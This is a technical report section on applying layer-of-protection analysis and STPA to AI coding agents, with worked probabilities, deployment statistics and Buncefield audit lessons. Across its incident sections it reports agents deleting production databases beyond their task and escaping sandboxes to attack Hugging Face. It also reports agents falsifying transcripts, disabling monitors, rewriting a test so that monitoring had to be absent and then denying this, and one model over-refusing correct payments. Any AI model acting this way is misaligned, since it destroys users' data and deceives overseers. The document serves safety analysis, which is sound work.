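Suppose three monitors read three independent sources and make independent errors. Each misses 1 bad action in 10 and wrongly blocks 1 good action in 20.

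| Rule | Bad actions allowed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring only two approvals nearly eliminates the false blocks, but it lets through 28 times as many bad actions. An analyst would then have to count the three monitors as one layer with a PFD of 0.028 instead of multiplying their three PFDs. The two-source rule for payments has a similar tradeoff, and it performed so well in the experiment partly because persuasion rarely got a fraud approved.

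An overly cautious monitor can also cause false blocks. Zanolini found that Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice e-mail contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, even though the line gave no instructions. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. If two monitors each independently refused 30% of correct payments and a rule engine approved them all, the two-source rule would let 91% through, while a rule requiring all three to agree would let through only 49%.

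Users who face too many interruptions may switch the checks off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In those sessions, the approver's PFD is 1.

Whether a company can give every layer a veto depends mostly on how often the action is needed for legitimate work. If staff want to delete ten old production databases a year, a false-block rate of 14% stops one or two of the deletions, and someone can sort those out by hand. An accounts department that makes 200 payments a day would have nearly 30 blocked every day. The coding agent deletes test databases as routinely as the accounts department makes payments. The company could therefore require every layer to approve a production deletion and use a looser rule for test databases, as long as the check that distinguishes them does not rely on the agent's own description.

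## What deployed agents and their incidents show

Researchers choose how many dangerous commands a layer faces in an experiment, but in deployment that number depends on what companies let their agents do and how closely people supervise them. Anthropic has published detailed figures on both.

### Irreversible actions in ordinary use

Claude scored nearly a million tool calls for risk and autonomy, and labelled each call's safeguards and whether the action could be undone. Anthropic reports that 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

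Claude based each label on the tool call, the system prompt and the conversation so far, and could answer that something was impossible to infer. Anthropic's staff could not read the customers' data for privacy reasons, so they checked the labels against internal data where possible. There, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Claude could not see.

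The 0.8% rate of irreversible actions helps only a little with estimating demand rates, because Anthropic's data do not include the share of those actions that are mistakes. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls on each of 250 working days would take 2,000 irreversible actions a year. If 1 in 1,000 of them were a mistake, the agent would make two harmful attempts a year, which is class W3 in the illustrative risk graph. If 1 in 10,000 were a mistake, the class would be W2.

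The figure is also a poor guide to consequence classes, because an unwanted email and a deleted customer database both count as irreversible. It averages over very different agents. Nearly half of the calls are for software engineering, and agents that make many small edits count for more than agents that finish a job in a few steps. An agent that answers customers' emails could have a far higher share of irreversible actions. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, which Anthropic could not separate from real work.

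People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, experienced users also review fewer actions before they run. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That can work for a long series of edits, but not for a deletion that takes effect before anyone can interrupt it.

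### What approval rates leave out

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence, because a careful user would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the requested actions were harmless.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 approval prompts are for dangerous commands, and users refuse 300 prompts. The refusals could include all 10 dangerous commands or none of them, and the approval rate would be 97% either way. The rate alone would show that users had approved a dangerous command only if more than 3% of the prompts were for dangerous commands. Measuring how many dangerous commands users approve requires knowing which commands were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment with 1,053 testers.

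The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests they read plans more carefully than single commands, although they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

For an approver's probability of failure on demand (PFD), it matters more how often people see a prompt at all. If the quarter of interactive sessions that started with prompts switched off in June also produced a quarter of the dangerous commands, even a perfect approver would have a PFD of 0.25. One who missed 1 in 10 of the commands they saw would have a PFD of about 0.33:

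0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325

Counts of blocked actions have a similar weakness because they can include harmless actions blocked by mistake. At Gusto, a payroll software company, the auto mode classifier blocked an action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is useful. But in Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

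Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how common such harm was across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, the rate of harmful sessions would have been slightly higher in auto mode. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

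### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The database was on Railway, a cloud platform. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds.

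When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the mistake closely resembles the one in the database example. The next table combines Crane's post with Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Safeguard | What it shared with the agent | Result |
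|---|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive actions | The agent had to interpret and obey them | It deleted the volume anyway |
| Access token created for managing web domains | The agent could read the file that contained it | The token worked for the whole account |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | The delay covered Railway's dashboard but not the programming interface the agent used | The deletion ran at once |
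| PocketOS's backups | The same command deleted them | PocketOS could not restore from them |
| Railway's off-site disaster backups | Nothing that the agent could reach | Railway recovered the data |

Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the setup process did not make it obvious which one to choose. On either account, PocketOS depended on a limit that its token did not have. Someone could have discovered this by trying to delete an empty volume with the same token.

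The disaster backups prevented permanent loss, but PocketOS had not known it could count on them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while its customers faced people who had come to collect cars. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. A company could credit such backups against permanent loss if the provider documented and tested them, but to credit them against an outage it would also need to know how long recovery would take.

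In February, Claude Code destroyed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a community for data engineers, including a database of nearly two million rows (petermccannstrain, *Tools Give Models Hands*). Amazon's support staff found a usable snapshot, and the data was back within about a day.

In the database example, the approver and the classifier both miss about 10.4% of bad commands, according to Anthropic's experiment. The next table adds the deletion delay (a PFD of 0.01) and a separate backup that fails 1 time in 10, assuming one bad command a year.

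| Arrangement | Calculation | Permanent losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on every route, no separate backup | 0.104 × 0.01 | 0.001 |
| No delay on the agent's route, backups deleted with the database | 0.104 × 1 × 1 | 0.104 |
| No delay on the agent's route, separate backup | 0.104 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Delay on every route, separate backup | 0.104 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0001 (the target) |

With PocketOS's arrangement, the company would lose its records about once every ten years. With both the delay and the backup, it would just about meet its target, if the assumed figures for them are right. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the deletion of backups. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would probably have given him enough time to stop it.

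### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents instead communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

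OpenAI relied on one barrier between the agents and the internet and another between the agents themselves. Both depended on a single internal service that supplied software packages, so they were not independent protection layers. Many agents could reach this service, and the service could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet and also used it to leave each other messages.

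Several other safeguards were absent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these tests ran without the system prompts, classifiers and automatic reviewers that protect its released products. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning, covered most of its internal coding agents but not these tests. A PFD measured on the company's products would not have applied to these tests. OpenAI later found that the ordinary product setup can make such attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. Much of that reduction would count as a lower initiating frequency, as with any system prompt.

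The remaining layer was people responding to alerts, and the alerts came early. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to one of the tests, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders took it offline and fixed the faults they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Detection worked at least in part each time, but people misjudged what the alerts meant.

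None of OpenAI's protection layers ended the attack on Hugging Face. The attack subsided on 12 and 13 July as many of the agents' runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and replaced stolen credentials. OpenAI's responders shut down the tests only after an alert on 19 July about later activity inside OpenAI's own systems.

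OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is a retrospective result for one incident that the company had studied closely, so it does not show how often the monitor would catch future incidents. Preventing the breach would also have required the people who received the alert to stop the run, which they did not do on 27 June. A new rule addresses this weakness more directly, because responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

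Monitors and investigators also depend on records of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. A company therefore needs a second record from a system the agent cannot write to, because logs that an agent can alter are not independent evidence about that agent.

The incident also shows that how often agents take bad actions can depend strongly on the task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. A company that estimated its initiating frequency from tasks its agent could finish might badly underestimate how often the agent would take bad actions when it got stuck.

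### Monitors that agents switched off

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened the company's monitoring (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). In the first, a researcher had told an agent not to post in Slack, a workplace chat service, while searching it. The agent first concluded that this instruction did not apply to automatic safety alerts, then concluded that it did and suppressed them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them.

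In the second case, the agent had explicit instructions from another agent never to disable the monitor. It passed the work to a subagent with a looser version of that instruction, which both then treated as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that ensured monitoring was present with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked whether the agent had removed the monitor, it said no.

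OpenAI was relying on a monitor whose settings, alerts and tests were all within the agent's reach. If a company had run the test regularly, as a plant tests a shut-off valve, the test would have passed even though the protection layer no longer existed. The user's question was a separate check, but it relied on the agent's own answer. Neither run stopped automatically, and neither case was rated severe enough to page the security team immediately.

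ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the behaviour may be what OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, and that the company has no satisfying explanation yet. The alerts were lost whatever the cause, but the cause affects which other layers would help. Clearer wording might make such mistakes rarer if the agents misread routine instructions, but if they tend to evade monitoring in particular, a second monitor they can reach would probably fail for the same reason.

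OpenAI had also seen several agents launch other software with monitoring turned off. The agents themselves were still monitored, but the software they launched was not. In response, OpenAI has specifically instructed its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. That reviewer was already supposed to stop agents from circumventing security measures, so the new instructions strengthen an existing layer that had a gap. Zorz reports that OpenAI also plans to automatically terminate any workload that lacks adequate monitoring. This seems more promising, provided that the system that terminates workloads takes no instructions from the agents.

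### From incidents to failure probabilities

Incident reports show some of a layer's failures but not how many demands it faced, so they can't be used to calculate its probability of failure on demand (PFD). Railway's lack of a delay let one known deletion through at PocketOS. If a layer failed once in 10 demands, its PFD would be about 0.1, but if it failed once in 10,000, its PFD would be about 0.0001. In the Hugging Face incident, it is unclear even how to count the demands. The 700 agents could count as 700 demands, or as one because they shared a message board and persuaded each other to join.

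An incident can still disprove a claimed PFD, without statistics, if it shows that the layer did not cover the route the command took. A delay that applies only to the dashboard has a PFD of 1 for commands that never pass through the dashboard. Before PocketOS lost its data, Railway already knew that its deletion delay covered only the dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard. The thread does not establish whether an agent issued the deletion command.

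Cases where a protection layer works get even less attention, though anyone estimating a PFD would need to count them. In May, danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, complained on the same forum that Railway's own agent had erased a database. According to an automated reply, the deletion had only been proposed and then discarded, so it never took effect. Anthropic has published three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company, including an attempt to kill processes across about 2,000 computing units. Anthropic chose those examples itself and gave no count of similar actions that got through.

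Companies also decide which failures to disclose. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents' use of wikis as message boards only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI says the industry lacks clear standards for such disclosures. METR wants outside investigators to have enough access to count similar incidents that occurred during training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

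Studying only accidents also makes shared causes look more common than they are. When two layers each miss 1 bad command in 10 and β is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each layer's misses have a common cause, that cause accounts for 55% of their joint misses. With three such layers, it accounts for 93%. So incidents are a good guide to which shared causes a company should remove, but a poor source for the value of β.

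Railway could collect some of the missing counts from its extended delay. Each mistaken deletion is a demand on the delay, which succeeds if the customer cancels within the 48 hours and fails if someone asks for the data too late. If the cases were independent and typical, 30 cancellations without a late request would support a PFD of 0.1. Railway would have to record whether an agent or a person made each deletion, and follow up on deletions that nobody cancelled, because some customers may not notice a loss until long after the data has gone.

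## Audits of layer of protection analysis in the fuel storage industry

A company with good failure counts can still get the wrong answer from layer of protection analysis (LOPA) if its analysts overlook scenarios or count one safeguard twice. Some of the best evidence on how analysts use the method comes from British fuel depots, which sent their calculations to regulators after the Buncefield explosion.

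### How the tank overflowed

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot with petrol. The official account of the causes, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes two main safeguards. (The authority is the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency acting together on major accident hazards.) A gauge showed control room staff the level, and a separate switch was supposed to stop the flow if the level rose too high.

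The tank gauge at Buncefield stuck at 3.05 a.m., and its three alarms didn't sound because they all used the same reading. The switch also failed, because the installers had left off the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. They apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from the tank's roof, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded just after 6 a.m. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025) puts the cost at over £1 billion.

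The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Chambers's example of a typical tank assumes 0.1 dangerous gauge failures a year. The figures are not directly comparable, because staff had dealt with the earlier faults before the tank overflowed. But staff had not logged all the faults, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed, so he would have given an analyst a failure rate that was far too low.

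Supervisors also relied on the alarms to decide when to stop filling, so an alarm was often part of normal operation instead of a second chance to catch a mistake. The COMAH Competent Authority adds that the gauge was unreliable and the switch was broken, and that each fault made the site more dependent on the other device. The control screen had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this.

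### The first studies

The board that investigated the explosion recommended that the industry agree on methods for deciding how reliable overfill protection should be. A task group of companies and regulators proposed LOPA, and sites began to submit studies. Companies seldom publish such studies, and these were especially useful because many analysts had applied the same method to much the same accident, so reviewers could see where the analysts' reasoning went wrong.

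The Health and Safety Laboratory reviewed an early batch of layer of protection analyses, and the Health and Safety Executive lists 19 problems from that review in its 2009 guidance. Analysts assumed that people make very few errors, counted the benefit of human checks more than once, and ignored common-cause equipment failures. They also used failure data without support from the site's own experience. Some of the problems were gaps in knowledge more than mistakes by analysts. For instance, nobody had good data on how likely a very large petrol cloud is to ignite.

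Several problems concerned the risk target. Some analysts used the total risk that a company would tolerate from all hazards as the target for a single event. If a site has ten hazards and each one just meets that total, the site's risk is ten times what the company meant to accept. A company that tolerates one permanent database loss in 10,000 years would make the same mistake if it allotted all of that risk to its coding agent, because staff errors and hardware faults can also destroy the database.

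### What persisted after the guidance

Regulators then asked the 50 British sites with relevant tanks for studies based on the new guidance. Chambers and Pearson report that the supporting evidence in some of these studies had improved. When Chambers first looked at such studies in 2006, most of the evidence consisted of engineers' statements that cited a single source. But many of the later studies still had serious faults. Chambers and Pearson don't give the number of studies with each fault, so their paper shows which mistakes trained analysts make but gives little evidence of how often they make them.

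The studies were persistently weak in their treatment of human error. Some assumed that an operator would make a mistake only once in 1,000 opportunities, and justified this rate as a middle value from a table in the process safety standard. Specialists at the Health and Safety Executive considered the rate very low and wanted strong evidence for it, including a task analysis, training, regular audits of the operator's work and records of past performance. None of the studies listed a human factors specialist on the team.

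Other analysts used a recognised method called HEART, which starts with a general error probability for a type of task and increases it for conditions such as time pressure. Some stopped after the first step, which made their operators look more reliable than they were. One engineer said his company had recorded the error probabilities it used, but he didn't know where they came from and remembered only that the company had always used them.

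Equipment data had similar problems. Some studies used a manufacturer's failure rate for a radar level sensor as the failure rate of the whole gauging system. This is too optimistic because other parts of the system can also fail. Chambers and Pearson give the example of a control system whose sensor, logic and valve have dangerous failure rates of 3.5, 1.5 and 5 per million hours. The system fails dangerously 10 times per million hours, nearly three times as often as the sensor alone. They also warn that two published sources may agree only because one copied its figure from the other.

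Many studies counted one fact twice. For example, an analyst might use the small number of workers at a site to argue both that someone is unlikely to be near the explosion and that the probability of death is low. The probability of death should be calculated assuming someone is already there. Some studies also used a smaller danger area than the one at Buncefield, where, according to the guidance, people could be killed up to 250 metres away outdoors and 400 metres away in ordinary buildings.

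### How much the answer can change

Chambers later used his example tank to compare two ways of doing LOPA. The worksheet in the original textbook covers one initiating event at a time. Analysts often take that event from one line of a hazard study and never look for other causes of the same accident. More careful analysts assess every cause separately and design for the worst one. Under the 2009 guidance, analysts instead add up the accident frequencies from all causes.

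The last column below follows from his figures. It shows how often the tank would explode, relative to the target, if the company installed a function with exactly the required probability of failure on demand (PFD).

| Initiating events included | Required PFD | Safety integrity level | Explosions relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inlet valve failing | 0.15 | None | 33 times |
| Only the gauge failing | 0.030 | SIL 1 | 6.7 times |
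| The worst single event | 0.017 | SIL 1 | 3.7 times |
| All five events | 0.0046 | SIL 2 | Equal to the target |

The tank and its safeguards are the same in every row. Chambers notes that the worst single event sometimes gives nearly the right answer, but an analyst has to do both calculations to find out whether it does.

Some of the faults found in the audits can change the result just as much. The next table shows their effects on Chambers's calculation with all five events. Each row applies one fault on its own, except the last, which adds to the row above it.

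| Assumption | Required PFD | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Chambers's figures | 0.0046 | SIL 2 |
| The alarm gets credit even when the gauge has stuck | 0.0053 | SIL 2 |
| People make each of three errors 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 200 | 0.013 | SIL 1 |
| Someone is in the danger area only 10% of the time | 0.046 | SIL 1 |
| Low staffing also cuts the probability of death to 0.1 | 0.46 | None |

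Crediting the alarm when the gauge has stuck clearly breaks the rules, but it has little effect here because human errors cause most of the risk. Choosing an error rate of 0.001 from a table lowers the requirement by a whole level, even though the choice looks minor. Counting low staffing twice removes the need for a rated safety function. A reviewer who checked only whether the layers were independent would miss these last two assumptions, which are the most damaging.

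These differences come from changing the assumptions for one tank. Real sites also differ in how often they fill their tanks, how they receive fuel and who lives nearby, so two studies can reach different answers without either being wrong.

### Do the audits discredit the method?

The reviewers Chambers and Pearson wanted people who can judge failure data to lead the studies, specialists to assess human error, and someone not involved in the study to review the result. The Health and Safety Executive also told analysts to test how much the result depends on their assumptions. According to Chambers, the fuel storage sector and other process industries in Britain now widely accept the guidance. He helped write it, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but neither he nor the other reviewers had an obvious reason to overlook mistakes in companies' studies.

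The reviewers could find these faults because LOPA requires an analyst to write down each frequency and probability, which is a good argument for using it. An outsider can ask where a value of 0.001 came from and recalculate the result with 0.005. A reviewer would have much less to check if a team had only stated that its safeguards were adequate.

The audits cannot show that a corrected study predicts accidents accurately, because the reviewers checked documents and did not compare the results with accident rates. An explosion with a target frequency of once in ten million years will almost never happen at any particular site, even if the calculation is wrong. The Environment Agency reports that in the past 13 years no major hazard site has had an accident with serious environmental effects beyond its boundary. This is encouraging, but such accidents were already rare, and sites also improved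 their equipment and management after Buncefield.

The audit findings are more worrying for companies that deploy agents. Many fuel sites made basic mistakes even though they had a published method, detailed guidance and a regulator who read their studies. A software company would have less failure data and probably no outside reviewer.

### Mistakes that agent deployers would probably repeat

The easiest mistake to repeat is taking a human error probability from a table. The usual value for alarms is 0.1, far below the 0.86 that Anthropic measured for approval prompts. Until the company has tested its own approvers, it should assume they provide almost no protection.

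Using a vendor's test result for a classifier as the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of the whole layer repeats the mistake of relying on the radar sensor's figure, because some bad commands may never reach the classifier. The company could send harmless test commands by every route the agent can use and count how many reach the classifier. It should also test the emergency stop, since a button on an agent's dashboard might do nothing, like the one at Buncefield.

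An analyst could count a safeguard or condition twice if the initiating frequency already reflects it. Suppose a company finds that its agent issues one bad deletion command a year across all its work. The agent can reach the production database in only 10% of its sessions, so an analyst multiplies the frequency by 0.1. But the agent could only have issued those commands in sessions where it had access, so the count already reflects the limited access and the calculated loss rate would be ten times too low. For each number, the analyst should write down which safeguards and conditions were in place during the measurement.

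Analysts may also underestimate how far the damage could spread, as some did with the danger area around a tank. They might list only what an agent's token is meant to access, when it can access much more, as at PocketOS. The company should therefore base its estimate of the consequence on tests of what the token can do.

Missing initiating events are harder to catch, because a reviewer sees only the events on the list. The Health and Safety Executive recommends a *demand tree*. The team writes the accident at the top of a page and keeps asking how it could happen, in each mode of operation, until it reaches causes whose frequency someone can estimate. A tree for the production database might begin like this:

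| Mode of operation | How the agent could delete the database |
|---|---|
| Normal work | It mistakes the production database for a test one |
| Start-up | Its setup script replaces an existing database with an empty one |
| Shutdown | It clears away a finished project's database that another service still uses |
| Maintenance | Its clean-up script runs with the wrong connection |
| Abnormal conditions | It deletes a storage volume to get past a credential fault |

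The last row describes what happened at PocketOS, and a team that considered only normal work could easily have missed it. The guidance tells teams to leave safeguards off the tree. Otherwise they may drop a cause because they expect the approval step to catch it, without noticing that it bypasses approval.

The company then has to add up the losses from all the causes, as in Chambers's calculation with all five events.

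Buncefield also suggests checking whether people's trust in each layer has weakened the other, a check that no worksheet includes. Programmers may read commands less carefully because they trust the classifier, and the team that maintains the classifier may tolerate more misses because a person also approves each command. Both layers would then be weaker than when the company tested them separately. The company could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command into ordinary work, with both layers running, and recording which of them stops it.

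---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out S2, the full text of RR716. According to the researcher's note, HSE's own RR716 page was refused as "not to be used", with a bar on seeking it under another address, and S2 comes from another address. The section therefore omits the figures and findings in your brief that rest on S2 (the 15 studies, the ranges of frequencies and PFDs, the single sensitivity test, and the recommendations for better protection) and covers the first review only through the other sources. If the bar does not apply to the report itself, those findings can go into "The first studies" and "Do the audits discredit the method?".

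## Hazard analyses that do without failure probabilities

A demand tree helps a team find the failures and mistakes that could start an accident. But an accident can also happen when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who worked with Knight on the experiment on separately written programs, argues that such accidents are becoming more common as software controls more systems, and that methods that follow chains of failures will keep missing them.

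### Accidents in which nothing failed

Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, describe an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the reactor's catalyst and cooling water. Its specification required it to respond to any fault it detected in the plant by sounding an alarm and leaving every control as it was. The computer received a warning about low oil in a gearbox just after it had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low rate, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, because the computer did what its specification required.

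The main example in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant and warming its reactors with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. As designed, an automatic system then closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and a reactor exploded.

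A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) could have credited the automatic closure in a scenario where liquid reaches the flare, and the relief devices in a separate high-pressure scenario. Each worksheet might have looked correct, but neither would have shown that the automatic closure could make the high-pressure scenario worse.

Leveson also objects to the way such methods combine probabilities. At Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant that released toxic gas in 1984, the scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration and alarms were all out of action. Multiplying their failure probabilities would have given a tiny probability of them all failing together, but financial pressure had led to poor maintenance and other cuts that weakened all of them.

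This objection matters most when the target is strict. Grattan (2019), in *Accounting for Emergent Failure Paths in LOPA*, argues that for targets below 0.0001 a year, unexamined system effects are more likely to invalidate the analysis than independent random failures are. The target in the database example is exactly 0.0001.

### The steps of STPA

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has failed. No step requires a probability.

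Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as the permanent loss of customer records. They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard here is that the only current copy of the records is somewhere the agent may delete it.

Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of the commands that people and systems give and the feedback they receive. A programmer gives tasks to the agent, the agent sends commands to the storage platform, and the platform reports the results. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, called a *process model*, which can be wrong even when no equipment has failed. The diagram shows commands without implying that anyone obeys them, which makes it suitable for agents.

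The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an American industry body, lists four ways in *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), which takes them from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The table applies them to an agent's command to delete a test database.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent leaves a test copy of customer records online after the tests end |
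| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The agent deletes a database that a colleague's test is still using |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent moves the live application to a test database, then deletes that database |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | A clean-up job keeps running after the task ends and deletes newer databases |

Finally, the analysts look for the causes of each unsafe command, including missing information, bad procedures and management decisions as well as broken parts. They also turn each unsafe command into a constraint that the system must enforce.

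### Two permitted actions that destroy the database

The third row of the table is a scenario that would not have appeared in the earlier LOPA. Suppose the agent helps with upgrades, so it has permission to change which database the live application uses. It also has permission to delete test databases without approval. During an upgrade, it creates a test database, copies the customer records into it and checks that everything works. It then switches the live application to the new database. A programmer reviews the switch and correctly approves it.

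The new database receives every new customer record but is still labeled "test". On Friday the agent deletes it in the weekly clear-out of test databases, and all the records added since the switch are lost. The deletion would have been harmless before the switch, because the switch would then have failed and the application would have stayed on the old database.

No safeguard malfunctioned. The platform's lock covers databases labelled "production", and the backup system skips those labelled "test". Staff received the same alert about test deletions that they receive every Friday. The label was correct when the agent created the database. The LOPA's initiating event was a deletion that the user's task did not call for, but here the user had asked for the clean-up.

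An analyst using STPA would ask what information the agent and the platform need before a deletion. The agent relies on the label and receives no signal that a live application has started using the database. One suitable constraint is that the platform must block the deletion of any database that a live application has used in the past 30 days. The platform can check this in its own connection records.

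### From constraints to rules for an agent's tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes a way to turn such constraints into rules that software can enforce. Its example is a calendar agent with tools that list events, change events and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. Each tool works correctly, but the agent causes harm by passing information from one tool to another.

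The analysis starts with what the people affected by the agent value. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The other attendees want prompt notice of changes to the meeting, so a late notice is also a loss. These losses lead to two requirements, which the paper then makes precise enough for a program to check. An email must not contain data that its recipient is not allowed to see, and by default only the people attending an event may see its details. After each change to an event, the agent must immediately email every attendee.

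Rules of this kind can forbid a sequence of actions, require one, allow one without confirmation, or make the agent ask the user. To apply them, a program needs information on which data are private and what each tool can do. The paper therefore proposes mandatory labels in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The labels would cover a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and whether its output is trustworthy.

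The researchers built a formal model of this system in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser checked every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. When the rules were added, it found no violations, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people.

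They did not test the rules on a working agent. They plan to build the program that would intercept tool calls, and to measure how many risky interactions the rules cover and whether users tire of confirming actions. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the calendar marks the medical appointment as public, the rules allow the email. If the label is "unsure", the system can ask the user, but the protection then depends on a human approver again, although that person should see far fewer prompts.

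Rules can also conflict. The paper suggests a cautious developer could forbid the agent from sending emails after it has listed the calendar's events. But the agent may need that list to find a clash, and a second rule requires it to email everyone after moving a meeting, so it could not finish the task while following both rules. The Alloy analyser could find such conflicts before deployment, which is an advantage over written instructions in a system prompt.

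### STPA on a coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. Their control structure has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, all acting directly or indirectly on the company's code. One unsafe command they found is the safety team shutting down the agent too late. Even if the shutdown works and the team makes the right decision, a slow procedure or a delayed warning can give the agent time to do damage, which a test of the shutdown command alone would not reveal.

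They also used the functional resonance analysis method, which looks for ways that ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. The same company policies set the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the monitor's alert thresholds. Over several months, staff might grant a few exceptions, remove alerts that never seem useful and leave review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken every layer.

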